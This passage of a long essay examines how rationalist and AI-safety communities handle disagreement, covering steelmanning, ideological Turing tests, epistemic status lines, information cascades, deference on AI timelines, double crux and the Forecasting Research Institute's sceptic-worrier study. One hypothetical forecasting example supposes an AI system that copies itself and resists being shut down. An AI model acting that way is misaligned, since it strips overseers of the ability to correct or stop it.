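The charge holds when people present the steelman as the opponent's own view, but not when they say openly that the argument is new. In a LessWrong discussion, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, one commenter offered a "somewhat-reasonable-position-adjacent-to-what-Yann-believes", which made clear that the position was not LeCun's own. But people may drop such labels when they repeat the argument. One reviewer of Davis's essay thought steelmanning often contributes to misleading people about what a person or group believes.

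Someone can also honestly write a steelman that is weaker than the original argument, because they judge its strength themselves. LeCun might well find the steelman above worse than his own argument, since it depends on a premise he thinks is false.

Steelmanning can even be a way to win an argument more thoroughly. A commenter on *In Favor of Steelmanning* describes fixing each fault in a bad argument and then showing that it fails anyway, and admits that this is "not a very nice way to act". This tests the idea harder than a quick rebuttal would, but the dissenter has to watch an opponent argue both sides. Critics of effective altruism have a similar complaint about "EA judo", in which defenders turn an attack on EA into advice for doing EA better.

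### Evidence from "consider the opposite"

The oldest relevant experiments concern a private habit close to steelmanning. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran one experiment on how people judge new evidence about social issues and another on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, they either told some participants to consider the opposite possibility or gave them materials that made it more salient. This corrected bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

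That result favours steelmanning over charity, since a specific mental task worked better than an appeal to be fair. A more recent test was much less encouraging. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) compared three techniques with a control group: considering the opposite, teaching people about bias, and telling them about social norms. It measured selective exposure (whether people choose to read what agrees with them) and biased assimilation (whether they rate evidence that supports their views more favourably). The social norms technique reduced selective exposure, but there was little evidence that considering the opposite did. None of the three significantly reduced biased assimilation.

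So the effect of imagining the other side may depend heavily on the task or the instructions, and people shouldn't assume that the exercise has made them impartial. The success of the social norms technique indirectly gives some support to the rationalist project. A community that expects its members to read opposing views might change what they read, even if imagining the other side does little to change how they judge it.

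### What happens when people take the ITT

Early trials were informal. *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) describes an attempt by the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin to simulate liberal arguments. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded, but they were on their guard because they knew who had written the arguments. Somin noted that a true test would have hidden the author's identity. Rationalists have since run tests on subjects such as vegetarianism, in 2015, and held one at a LessWrong meetup in 2023. LessWrong's index page, *Ideological Turing Tests*, lists only a handful of trials over more than a decade, although Bensinger wanted to make the test a standard part of arguments.

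In *The Ideological Turing Test*, psychologists Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people in Britain from opposite sides of three disputes and asked each for three reasons that a supporter of each side might give. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An opponent's imitation passed if supporters agreed with it at least as much as with the average genuine argument for their side. The researchers also used an absolute standard, which required supporters to choose "agree" or "strongly agree".

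| Person arguing for the other side | Passed against genuine arguments | Passed the absolute standard |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegan | 71% | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 54% | 49% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| Leave voter (Brexit) | 64% | 46% |
| Remain voter (Brexit) | 66% | 44% |

Vegans look like poor imitators on the absolute standard only because non-vegans were lukewarm about every argument, including their own side's. Brand and colleagues had thought people in a minority, such as vegans, might do better because they hear the opposing view more often, but found no advantage. More surprisingly, people who often read about the subject or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass.

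People who passed the test thought somewhat better of their opponents, but the difference was sometimes tiny. On Brexit, 41 per cent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 per cent of those who failed. The researchers also made the test easier by deleting sneers from participants' answers. When one participant, asked to speak for vaccine refusers, wrote about "those idiots" who think they will become magnetic, the raters saw only a first-person statement about becoming magnetic.

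Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study in which 902 people wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half were lying about their party. Another 746 people, offered a bonus for accuracy, guessed which statements were real and did no better than chance, even on statements supposedly from their own party. Strong partisans faked as well as moderates did, and writers could not tell how convincing they had been.

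A statistical model, however, told the fakes from the real ones about 70 per cent of the time, so they differed in ways that human readers missed. Readers also said "real" too often, and they couldn't ask questions, whereas Caplan's design allowed an hour of them. On an equally partisan subject, Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, offered Americans a reward for accurately describing the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, and used language-processing algorithms to measure their blind spots. According to Experimental History's summary, people didn't do a good job. An hour of questions, or a careful comparison with what believers write, may well expose gaps that readers miss in a single paragraph.

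In three experiments by Younis, participants read exchanges between two speakers about charitable giving and judged speakers who misrepresented the other side to be less trustworthy and less reasonable. But these participants could compare the misrepresentation with what the other speaker had said. When AI researchers describe an absent sceptic to colleagues who have never read the sceptic's work, the colleagues can't make that comparison.

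### Speaking for absent dissenters

The high pass rates suggest that researchers could state common objections to their views fairly well, at least if those objections are as familiar as the arguments about Brexit. But a statement only has to sound typical to pass. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked what the other side would say rather than for its best reasons, so repeating the best-known ones was a good strategy. A real dissenter may be most useful for having evidence that the rest of the group has never heard and so can't imitate, as when each student in the pilot experiment held part of the file.

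Steelmanning is a little more promising here because it can produce an argument that no one has made before, but it draws only on what the steelmanner knows. It is also a form of assigned dissent, with the weakness that Nemeth found in devil's advocates. Unlike a real sceptic, an imaginary one can't object that a reply missed the point or raise the matter again later.

Understanding an opponent's view does not necessarily resolve the disagreement. In one project on AI risk, sceptics and worriers learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but their views did not converge. Accurate summaries are still worthwhile because they at least let people argue about what they actually disagree on.

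A group with no sceptics could write the best sceptical case it can and then pay a real sceptic to correct it. The sceptic should be free to say that the group has answered the wrong argument, and to add evidence the group didn't have. In the example above, LeCun or someone who shares his view could quickly say whether the imitation left out the main point, an omission its author might never notice.

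## Stating epistemic status and marking deference

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, authors often begin a post with an "epistemic status" line. Some also report how much work they did, or say whose judgement they are relying on so that readers don't mistake ten people repeating one source for ten people who reached the same view independently.

### Status lines, effort notes and confidence tags

According to the EA Forum's explainer, *Epistemic status*, an epistemic status line should cover how confident the author is, how much reputation they will stake on the post, and what tests the argument has passed. Authors can also use the line to declare a bias or limited experience. One author arguing for vegetarianism admitted to "highly motivated reasoning". An information security consultant warned that the whole post was based on a year in a junior role and five projects.

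The LessWrong writer Raemon (2016), in *Epistemic Effort*, suggested that authors report what they had done to check an idea, and opened the post with an example:

| Part of Raemon's note | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| "Thought seriously for 5 minutes about it." | Raemon did some deliberate checking, but not much. A reader who has spent an hour on the question has little reason to defer. |
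| "Thought a bit about how to test it empirically." | Raemon hasn't run a test. |
| "Spelled out my model a little bit." | Some of the reasoning is in the post, so a critic can look for the faulty step. |
| "I'm >80% confident this is worth trying and seeing what happens." | The number applies to a modest claim. Raemon isn't 80 per cent sure that the idea will work. |
| "Spent 45 min writing post." | The post is a fairly quick piece of writing, which has little bearing on whether it is right. |

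Raemon's scale of effort runs from idle musing to a literature review or randomised trial. One commenter objected that five minutes of thought about economics by Robin Hanson may be worth more than five hours by an average undergraduate. Raemon replied that readers who know Hanson can allow for that, and that "pretty confident" would be less informative than a statement of effort from either person.

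The essayist Gwern Branwen instead uses a fixed vocabulary. *About This Website* describes giving each essay one of eight confidence tags, from "certain" through "possible" to "impossible", and separate tags for how finished the essay is and how much its topic matters. The tags are quick to read, but one tag can't show which of a long essay's many claims are weak. The words may also mean different things to different people. One of Raemon's commenters recalled that intelligence analysts gave very different probabilities when asked what they meant by words like "likely".

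### Reasoning transparency

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser wrote a more demanding guide for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much of AI safety. He starts from a question that readers ask of any report, "How should I update my view in response to this?" To help readers answer it, he says authors should open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, show which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

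Muehlhauser's advice to state what kind of support a claim has is probably the most useful to a dissenter. Muehlhauser lists more than a dozen kinds, including careful study of research the author feels qualified to judge, a quick skim of research the author can't judge well, and a vague impression from conversations. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser introduced a claim about sleep monitors with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" and admitted that some cost estimates came from vague memories, which makes it easy for a critic to see which claims to challenge. In a report on consciousness, Muehlhauser warned readers that its four main philosophical assumptions were beliefs held before the investigation, not findings from it.

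An author can honestly state what a view is based on and still give critics nothing to check. In one of the guide's examples, the author based a view on "a large number of undocumented conversations" and therefore didn't expect to convince anyone. Saying so is better than pretending to have a full argument, but if a funder bases a decision on such conversations, an outsider who disagrees can't respond to what was said in them.

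### How a cascade hides evidence

The main theoretical argument for this labelling comes from economics. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how people who reason correctly and don't care about fitting in can still reach the wrong conclusion by copying one another.

In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person receives a private signal, which is right with probability p. Each also sees what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices. Let p be 0.7.

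The first person simply follows their signal. The second can work out what that signal was. If the second person's own signal matches it, they make the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel out and they toss a coin. So after two people there are three possibilities:

- Both choose correctly: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595
- Both choose wrongly: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195
- They choose differently: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21

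If the first two people agree and the third person's signal points the other way, that signal cancels the first person's, leaving only the second person's choice as evidence. The second person repeats a correct choice 85 per cent of the time and a wrong one 65 per cent of the time, so the repetition is weak evidence that the choice was correct. The odds are 85 to 65, a probability of about 57 per cent, so the third person should copy the other two.

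The third person would have made this choice with either signal, so it gives the fourth no new information. The fourth is in the same position and copies too, as does everyone afterwards. This is an information cascade, in which the choices of a thousand people provide no more evidence than the first two choices did.

If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The chance that the group eventually falls into a wrong cascade is therefore the chance that a pair agrees on the wrong choice (0.195) divided by the chance that a pair agrees at all (0.79), or about 25 per cent.

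If eleven people publish their signals and go with the majority, they are wrong only when at least six of the signals are wrong. The chance of exactly six wrong signals is 462 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7⁵, or 5.7 per cent, where 462 is the number of ways to pick six people out of eleven. Seven wrong signals add 1.7 per cent, eight add 0.4, and nine or more add less than 0.1. The total is about 8 per cent. With the same evidence, people who publish their signals as well as their choices make a third as many mistakes as they would if they published only their choices.

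Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that cascades are fragile because they rest on little information. With p at 0.7, the odds in favour of the cascade never rise above about 3 to 1, however many people join it. If one member publishes a contrary signal, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1. The next person with a contrary signal should then follow it, and people's choices become informative again. This is a strong argument for stating a private doubt even while going along with the group.

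### Why real beliefs pool less well

The 8 per cent figure assumes that each person's signal is independent of the others. If the eleven people instead got their signals from three independent reports, read by four, four and three people, and each report had a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be wrong whenever at least two reports were wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22 per cent, so publishing every signal would be hardly better than a cascade. If people also name their sources, readers can at least see that they have three pieces of evidence rather than eleven, but someone still has to find more.

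AI safety probably has this problem, since many of its researchers learned the basic arguments from the same essays. But researchers publish their reasons as well as their conclusions, whereas Bikhchandani and colleagues chose to study the least informative case, where people see only each other's actions. Their 2024 review with Omer Tamuz, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, covers thirty years of research and notes that learning from others can pool information efficiently as well as block it.

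### Independent impressions

An independent impression is what someone would believe from their own evidence and reasoning. They can consider other people's arguments, but not the mere fact that those people hold a view. An all-things-considered belief also reflects that fact. The usual advice is to act on the all-things-considered belief but to tell other people the independent impression too.

A researcher might put the chance of a certain kind of AI disaster at 5 per cent, then move to 25 because several colleagues they respect say 40. If the researcher reports only the 25, the colleagues hear mild agreement and may become more confident, although the researcher's own evidence supported a lower estimate. This is why *EA Concepts* recommends that people in a group discussion share their initial impressions, even if they have since revised them.

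The idea is almost as old as the rationalist community. The EA Forum's entry *Independent impression* traces it to Overcoming Bias, where a commenter, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted word for someone's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Hal Finney asked readers for a name, and Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression". In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed on LessWrong that people distinguish their impressions, based on evidence they had verified themselves, from their beliefs, which also drew on other people's impressions.

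Hanson liked the proposal but doubted that the line between impressions and beliefs was so clear. It is unclear whether someone who has just looked something up in an encyclopedia, or someone who vaguely remembers doing so years ago, is reporting an impression or a belief. The problem is serious for AI, where hardly anyone has personally verified more than a small part of the evidence. Explaining more fully where a view came from is more informative than using either label, but it takes longer to write.

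It also matters when people record their views. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, Asch-style errors fell most sharply when people wrote down an answer before hearing the others. Someone who has read forum debates for years and then reports an independent impression has to reconstruct what they would have thought without those debates, and may not be able to. A committee can avoid this problem by collecting written views before its members talk.

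### Who defers to whom about AI timelines

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) applied these ideas to predictions of when very advanced AI will arrive. Clarke suspected that few people who reported such predictions had worked them out themselves, and that the community's knowledge might all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Anyone who treated the reports as independent would think they had far more evidence than they did. Clarke suggested that people name whoever they defer to, or admit "I honestly don't know who to defer to".

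Clarke also used the post to advertise a survey about whom people deferred to most on timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report for Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky, and the researchers Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo were the next most common answers. But Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions, so the list overstates the number of separate sources.

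These data are limited because the respondents chose to take part, many may not have been researchers, and the survey didn't measure how much weight they gave each person they named. Some may have named themselves because having one's own view is admired. One LessWrong user admitted being strongly influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates even when the view felt independent.

People can also defer without noticing. A commenter on Clarke's post described hearing that AI is a certain number of years away "because XYZ technical reasons". The listener thinks the reasons were persuasive, but may be trusting the speaker, who may have left out the counterarguments. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller added that people also show "anti-deference". If a critic the community dislikes argues that AI progress will be slow, members may become more confident that it will be fast.

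Deferring isn't always a mistake. Another commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said AI would soon reach a certain milestone. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, and those Gaensbauer asked had heard that it came from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. The people repeating his prediction were right too, but they were all relying on one expert's judgement, and almost none of them could explain it.

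### Making doubts cheaper to post

A status line can also help its writer. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018), Devon Zuegel describes writing a well-researched piece about Singapore which argued that totalitarian government might make sense on a very small scale. Zuegel could argue the opposite just as well, and leaned that way, so the piece sat in a folder for years. Then Zuegel noticed that sharing the idea with a friend felt fine, because people can say how unsure they are in conversation, and that a blogger could do the same.

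This is only one writer's experience, but it concerns the kind of view a community might otherwise never hear. Someone who half suspects that a popular AI safety project is misguided can post that suspicion, marked "low confidence, two hours' thought", without having to defend it as a settled position. *Epistemic status* argues that such labels can also improve the replies, since commenters may feel more welcome to point out flaws when the author is openly uncertain.

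Effort notes may work less well for this purpose. One of Raemon's commenters thought that people who lack social confidence find it easier to contribute if they can write "not confident", but might be embarrassed to admit how long a modest post took them. But another liked effort notes because nobody would judge a half-formed idea marked as idle musing.

A low-confidence label makes a doubt easier to post, but it also gives busy people an excuse not to read it. It doesn't make the head of a laboratory any more likely to answer.

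### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Authors may fear that if they admit uncertainty, readers will stop trusting them. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate, some saw a numerical range as well, and some read that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

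| Average trust | Estimate alone | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| In the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to either rating. Across the four experiments combined, ranges did reduce trust in the number, but only slightly. Among 1,531 readers of an unemployment article on the BBC site, those shown a range found the figure less certain but no less trustworthy. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that vague caveats damaged trust more than ranges did.

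So authors who put numbers on their uncertainty risk little. But a status line is supposed to stop readers from trusting a guess too much, and a small effect on trust makes it less useful for that. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues varied the width of the range, and even a range four times as wide as the narrowest didn't make the number seem significantly more uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty but not how large it was. If forum readers behave the same way, "60 per cent" and "90 per cent" at the top of a post may affect them about equally.

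Expressing uncertainty can make an adviser more attractive. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people made forecasts after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advisers who gave probabilities or ranges. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. The exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

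*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Many rationalist readers are probably reflective thinkers, so a careful "75 per cent" may make them defer more. Certainty still persuades the general public somewhat. In an experiment with 1,018 people, a restaurant recommendation was slightly more persuasive if its writer sounded certain, and whether the writer was an expert made no clear difference.

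These were mostly strangers judging statistics, forecasts or restaurants. A researcher reading a colleague's post knows other things about the author, and may have more reason to read the label closely.

### Hedges, unchecked labels and borrowed numbers

A status line can protect an author from blame. An author who writes 5,000 forceful words under the heading "just rough thoughts" gets the credit if people are convinced, and can tell any critic that it was only a guess. *Epistemic status* warns that such labels may make authors wrongly confident that they have hedged enough, while readers still accept the conclusion, especially from someone with high status. It advises authors to repeat their doubts in the body of the post. A useful hedge also names a weak point that critics can check, such as "I haven't checked whether this holds for larger models," rather than a general "I could be wrong"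 that applies to any claim.

Hardly anyone checks whether epistemic status labels are accurate. Raemon predicted that some authors would make a token effort, such as trying something on a couple of people and calling it a randomised trial. When Raemon proposed in 2018 that LessWrong add a status field to its posts, one commenter supported the idea only if authors had to choose from a fixed list. A fixed list would make labels easier to compare but no more accurate. To check an author's "80 per cent" claims, someone has to collect many of them and count how many came true, and a claim like "this is worth trying" may never have a clear outcome.

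Muehlhauser sometimes avoided this problem by stating a confidence level for a claim that readers could test. The insomnia report included about 70 systematic reviews, and Muehlhauser was 70 per cent confident of having missed fewer than five that met certain criteria. Readers with library access could test this by searching for missed reviews. Similarly, Branwen has considered adding long-term predictions to essays so that readers could later see which ideas had held up.

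People can also easily repeat estimates they didn't form themselves. Someone with no model of AI progress can hear a respected colleague say "15 per cent" and repeat it, and the next listener counts it as a second estimate. A judge in EA's 2022 criticism contest was troubled by an apparent cascade of this kind in AI risk circles, and in one project on AI risk, forecasters expected to change their estimates if their peers did. As a check, Clarke suggests asking people how they arrived at their timelines. Gaensbauer had tried this for a year, mostly online, and reported that people generally didn't answer.

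## Finding the crux of a disagreement

Asking people for their crux, meaning what would change their view, demands more of them than asking how they reached it. If nobody has to say what would change the policy, a group can invite objections for years without acting on them, as Johnson's advisers did with George Ball.

### Double crux, step by step

CFAR teaches a technique called double crux to pairs of people who disagree about a claim. They look for a second claim that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about the first. Duncan Sabien's chapter *Double Crux* in CFAR's handbook divides the search into five steps.

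1. **Find a disagreement.** Priya thinks the company releases its models too hastily. Daniel thinks it is careful enough.
2. **Make it concrete.** They define their terms and look for a specific case, preferably about what to do. They settle on whether to delay the next model by three months so that outside testers can examine it.
3. **Look for double cruxes.** Priya wants the delay because she thinks outsiders would find serious faults that the company's own testers miss. Daniel thinks they would find almost nothing new. Each says that being wrong about this would change their mind.
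4. **Imagine each answer.** Daniel pictures the outsiders finding three serious faults, and notices that he would still oppose the delay. He is worried that a less careful rival would release its model first.
5. **Repeat.** Priya admits that she would oppose the delay too if it put that rival in the lead. How far behind the rival is turns out to matter to both of them.

The two sides can now give outside testers an older model for two weeks and find out what is known about the rival. In Sabien's account, they succeed when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the delay. For example, both might accept that the company should wait if outsiders find serious faults and the rival is more than three months behind.

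Priya could have written an excellent steelman of Daniel's view of testing and never learned about the rival. Double crux needs a sincere dissenter, and it makes both people examine their own reasons. But both must also want to find out who is right. Sabien points out that someone trying to win has a motive to bury their real crux in a list of eleven supporting points. And if Daniel runs the company, he can decline to take part.

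Searching their own beliefs for cruxes can also distract people from looking things up. One reader of the handbook described rationalists who used double crux on a question similar to whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. None of them knew any surgery, but they looked for a testable claim among their existing beliefs instead of opening a textbook.

### Lewis's objections and CFAR's replies

In 2017 Gregory Lewis published a detailed critique of double crux. His main objection was that careful people usually believe things for many reasons, none of them decisive. If so, most disagreements have no single crux, and people who search for one may exaggerate the importance of whichever reason they name.

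Lewis supported this with an argument from probability. If Priya would not support the delay unless outsiders would find serious faults, she can't be more confident in the delay than she is in the faults. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the delay is right but only 60 per cent sure that outsiders would find serious faults. She must then have other reasons for wanting the delay, and the faults are a strong consideration rather than a crux. Lewis expected at least a quarter of the cruxes that careful thinkers named to fail this test.

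His rule assumes a strict definition of a crux, on which Priya would stop supporting the delay if there were no faults. A looser definition doesn't help her much. Even if she were certain about the delay if there were faults, she would have to remain 75 per cent sure of it without them, since 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 90. Learning that she was wrong about the faults would therefore hardly change her mind.

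Lewis also noticed that Sabien thought a belief surprisingly often had a single crux, while a colleague at CFAR wrote that a typical belief had many. This difference affects how people should use the technique, because someone who expects only one crux will stop looking after finding one.

Lewis's last objection was that CFAR's evidence consisted of its instructors' impressions and participants' reports that conversations had gone well. He compared the technique with psychotherapy, where schools with incompatible theories seem to work about equally well, perhaps because they all provide a sympathetic listener. Similarly, two people who spend an hour trying to understand each other may make progress whether or not they look for cruxes.

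Eli Tyre, who was then doing most of CFAR's work on the technique, replied that single cruxes were more common than Lewis thought, especially when people with similar goals disagreed about what to do next. Someone may have a dozen reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, but none of them matter if that person is on the Moon. Tyre also described a real dispute about open borders, in which one person was astonished to learn that the other expected almost no increase in immigration if the borders opened. They settled this with published statistics and a rough calculation.

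Sabien defended the formal procedure on the grounds that it leads people to adopt good habits, such as curiosity and a willingness to be wrong, which they don't adopt when an instructor just recommends them. That may be true, but it makes the technique harder to test. If a conversation goes well without producing a double crux, defenders of the technique can still count the conversation as a success.

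Tyre conceded that double crux was hard to use successfully, and that most of the complete resolutions Tyre could recall were between CFAR staff, who knew the technique very well. Tyre thought most of the technique's value came from using parts of it in ordinary conversation and from giving people the word "crux". Sabien's handbook chapter gives its epistemic status as "Preliminary/tentative" and says the technique has yet to receive formal study.

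### The MIRI conversations

In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began publishing long written conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who thought he was too pessimistic. He argued with Richard Ngo mainly about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and with Paul Christiano about whether AI would transform the economy gradually or change the world abruptly.

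These were sincere, public disagreements between well-informed people. But Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a near-term event on which their theories' predictions clearly differed, because both theories allowed for several years of fairly similar progress first. They eventually found a question about a mathematics contest and bet on it, but their main disagreement remained.

### Eight weeks of discussion between sceptics and worriers

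In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, organised a much more systematic search for cruxes as an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that by the end of an earlier four-month FRI tournament, neither specialists nor generalist forecasters had materially changed the other side's views. Some critics blamed a lack of engagement or a shortage of people who could make the case for AI risk well.

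Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to meet those criticisms in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) and two domain experts. The concerned group was found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider EA community. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

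For eight weeks, the participants debated on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Between the start and the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

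Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic doubled a forecast simply because most other people's were higher.

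Each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks. The programme was also lopsided, since the sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and held three sessions with experts on it, while the concerned group had no comparable course in scepticism. The project was therefore a more thorough test of whether the sceptics would change their minds than of whether the concerned group would.

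The two sides agreed about more than their forecasts suggest. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people miserable. The median concerned participant gave 40 per cent. But the sceptics expected any such disaster to come much later. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

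Sceptics and concerned participants also used the same kind of argument to reach opposite conclusions. Sceptics said extinction was unlikely because many separate things would have to go wrong, while concerned participants said many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Listing the steps more carefully would not settle which outcome should count as the default.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise traced the disputes mainly to different forecasts and ideas of cause and effect, and much less to moral differences. That is mildly encouraging because evidence can in principle settle a forecast, though the evidence might arrive too late to be useful.

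In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. These scholars also rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One reported a definite change of mind after finding that a decision in the team's own analysis partly explained why its results contradicted the existing model. All of them had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the survey leaves out collaborations that collapsed. They also had an advantage over FRI's participants, who spent eight weeks exchanging arguments, because they could design an experiment together and look at the results.

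### Measuring how much a question matters

FRI's participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. To compare the most promising ones, the researchers asked for three numbers: the chance that the catastrophe (U) would happen, the chance that the crux event (C) would happen, and the chance of U if C happened. They used these to calculate the chance of U if C did not happen.

The first measure, value of information (VOI), is how much one person expects to learn about U from finding out whether C happens. It relies on a standard way of comparing two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

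KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is the right probability, this is how much better a forecaster can expect to score by saying p instead of q, under a rule that scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The formula for VOI is:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often mattered more than one from 15 to 18 per cent. Their worked examples use base 10. They also give each VOI as a percentage of the highest possible score, which is the score of a question whose answer would settle whether U happens.

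The second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), is how much closer two people should end up once they know the answer. The gap between their probabilities a and b is the divergence in both directions added together:

Gap(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

The two people usually disagree about how likely C is, so the researchers combine their estimates by converting them to odds, multiplying the odds and taking the square root. If c is the resulting probability, then:

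VOD = gap now − [c × gap if C + (1 − c) × gap if not C]

A positive VOD means the answer should, on average, bring the two people's views closer together, and a negative VOD means it should move them further apart.

In a hypothetical example, Nadia is worried about AI and Tom is not. The crux of their disagreement might be whether evaluators will report by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and resist being shut down.

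| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that evaluators report these abilities | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of a catastrophe if they do | 35% | 5.5% |
| Chance of a catastrophe if they don't | 10% | 0.5% |

Nadia's VOI is 0.4 × 0.0264 + 0.6 × 0.0159, or about 0.020. That is 9 per cent of 0.217, the most she could learn from any question. Tom's VOI is only 0.0028, but that is 11 per cent of his maximum, which is just 0.024 because he is already nearly certain.

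To calculate the VOD, we start with the odds Nadia and Tom give the report, 0.667 and 0.111. The square root of their product is 0.272, which is a probability of about 21 per cent. The gap is 0.265 now, and would be 0.285 if evaluators report the abilities and 0.128 if they don't. The expected gap afterwards is therefore 0.21 × 0.285 + 0.79 × 0.128, or about 0.161. The VOD is the expected reduction in the gap, about 0.103, which is 39 per cent of the present gap.

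Nadia's and Tom's estimates would not necessarily move closer together. If evaluators report the abilities, both will worry more, and Nadia's estimate will rise further than Tom's. The gap narrows on average because a report is fairly unlikely by their combined estimate, and without one Nadia's estimate falls by half.

### Why one near-term question rarely settles a large disagreement

Nadia's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might move to, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She expects a 40 per cent chance of moving to 35 and a 60 per cent chance of moving to 10, and 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 10 = 20, her current estimate. If the sum came to 25, she would already have reason to believe 25. Someone with consistent beliefs can expect to change their mind, but can't expect the average change to be in a particular direction. They may think a small move one way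 is likely, but only if they also allow for a less likely, larger move the other way.

One of FRI's sceptics had guessed that events in the next seven years had about a 50 per cent chance of changing their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. During the project, it occurred to them that this meant the forecast must already be too low, and they raised it tenfold.

The same rule limits how much sceptics can expect any near-term event to change their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it above 1 per cent, because that possibility alone would bring their average expected estimate above 0.1 per cent.

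A crux is decisive if knowing the answer would bring two people into complete agreement. For that to be possible, they must currently disagree about the answer at least as much as they disagree about the main question. Suppose Nadia and Tom would both put the risk of catastrophe at 40 per cent after a "yes" and at zero after a "no". To hold their present views of 20 per cent and 1 per cent, Nadia must think a "yes" is 50 per cent likely and Tom must think it is 2.5 per cent likely. They would have to disagree more about the next few years than about the catastrophe.

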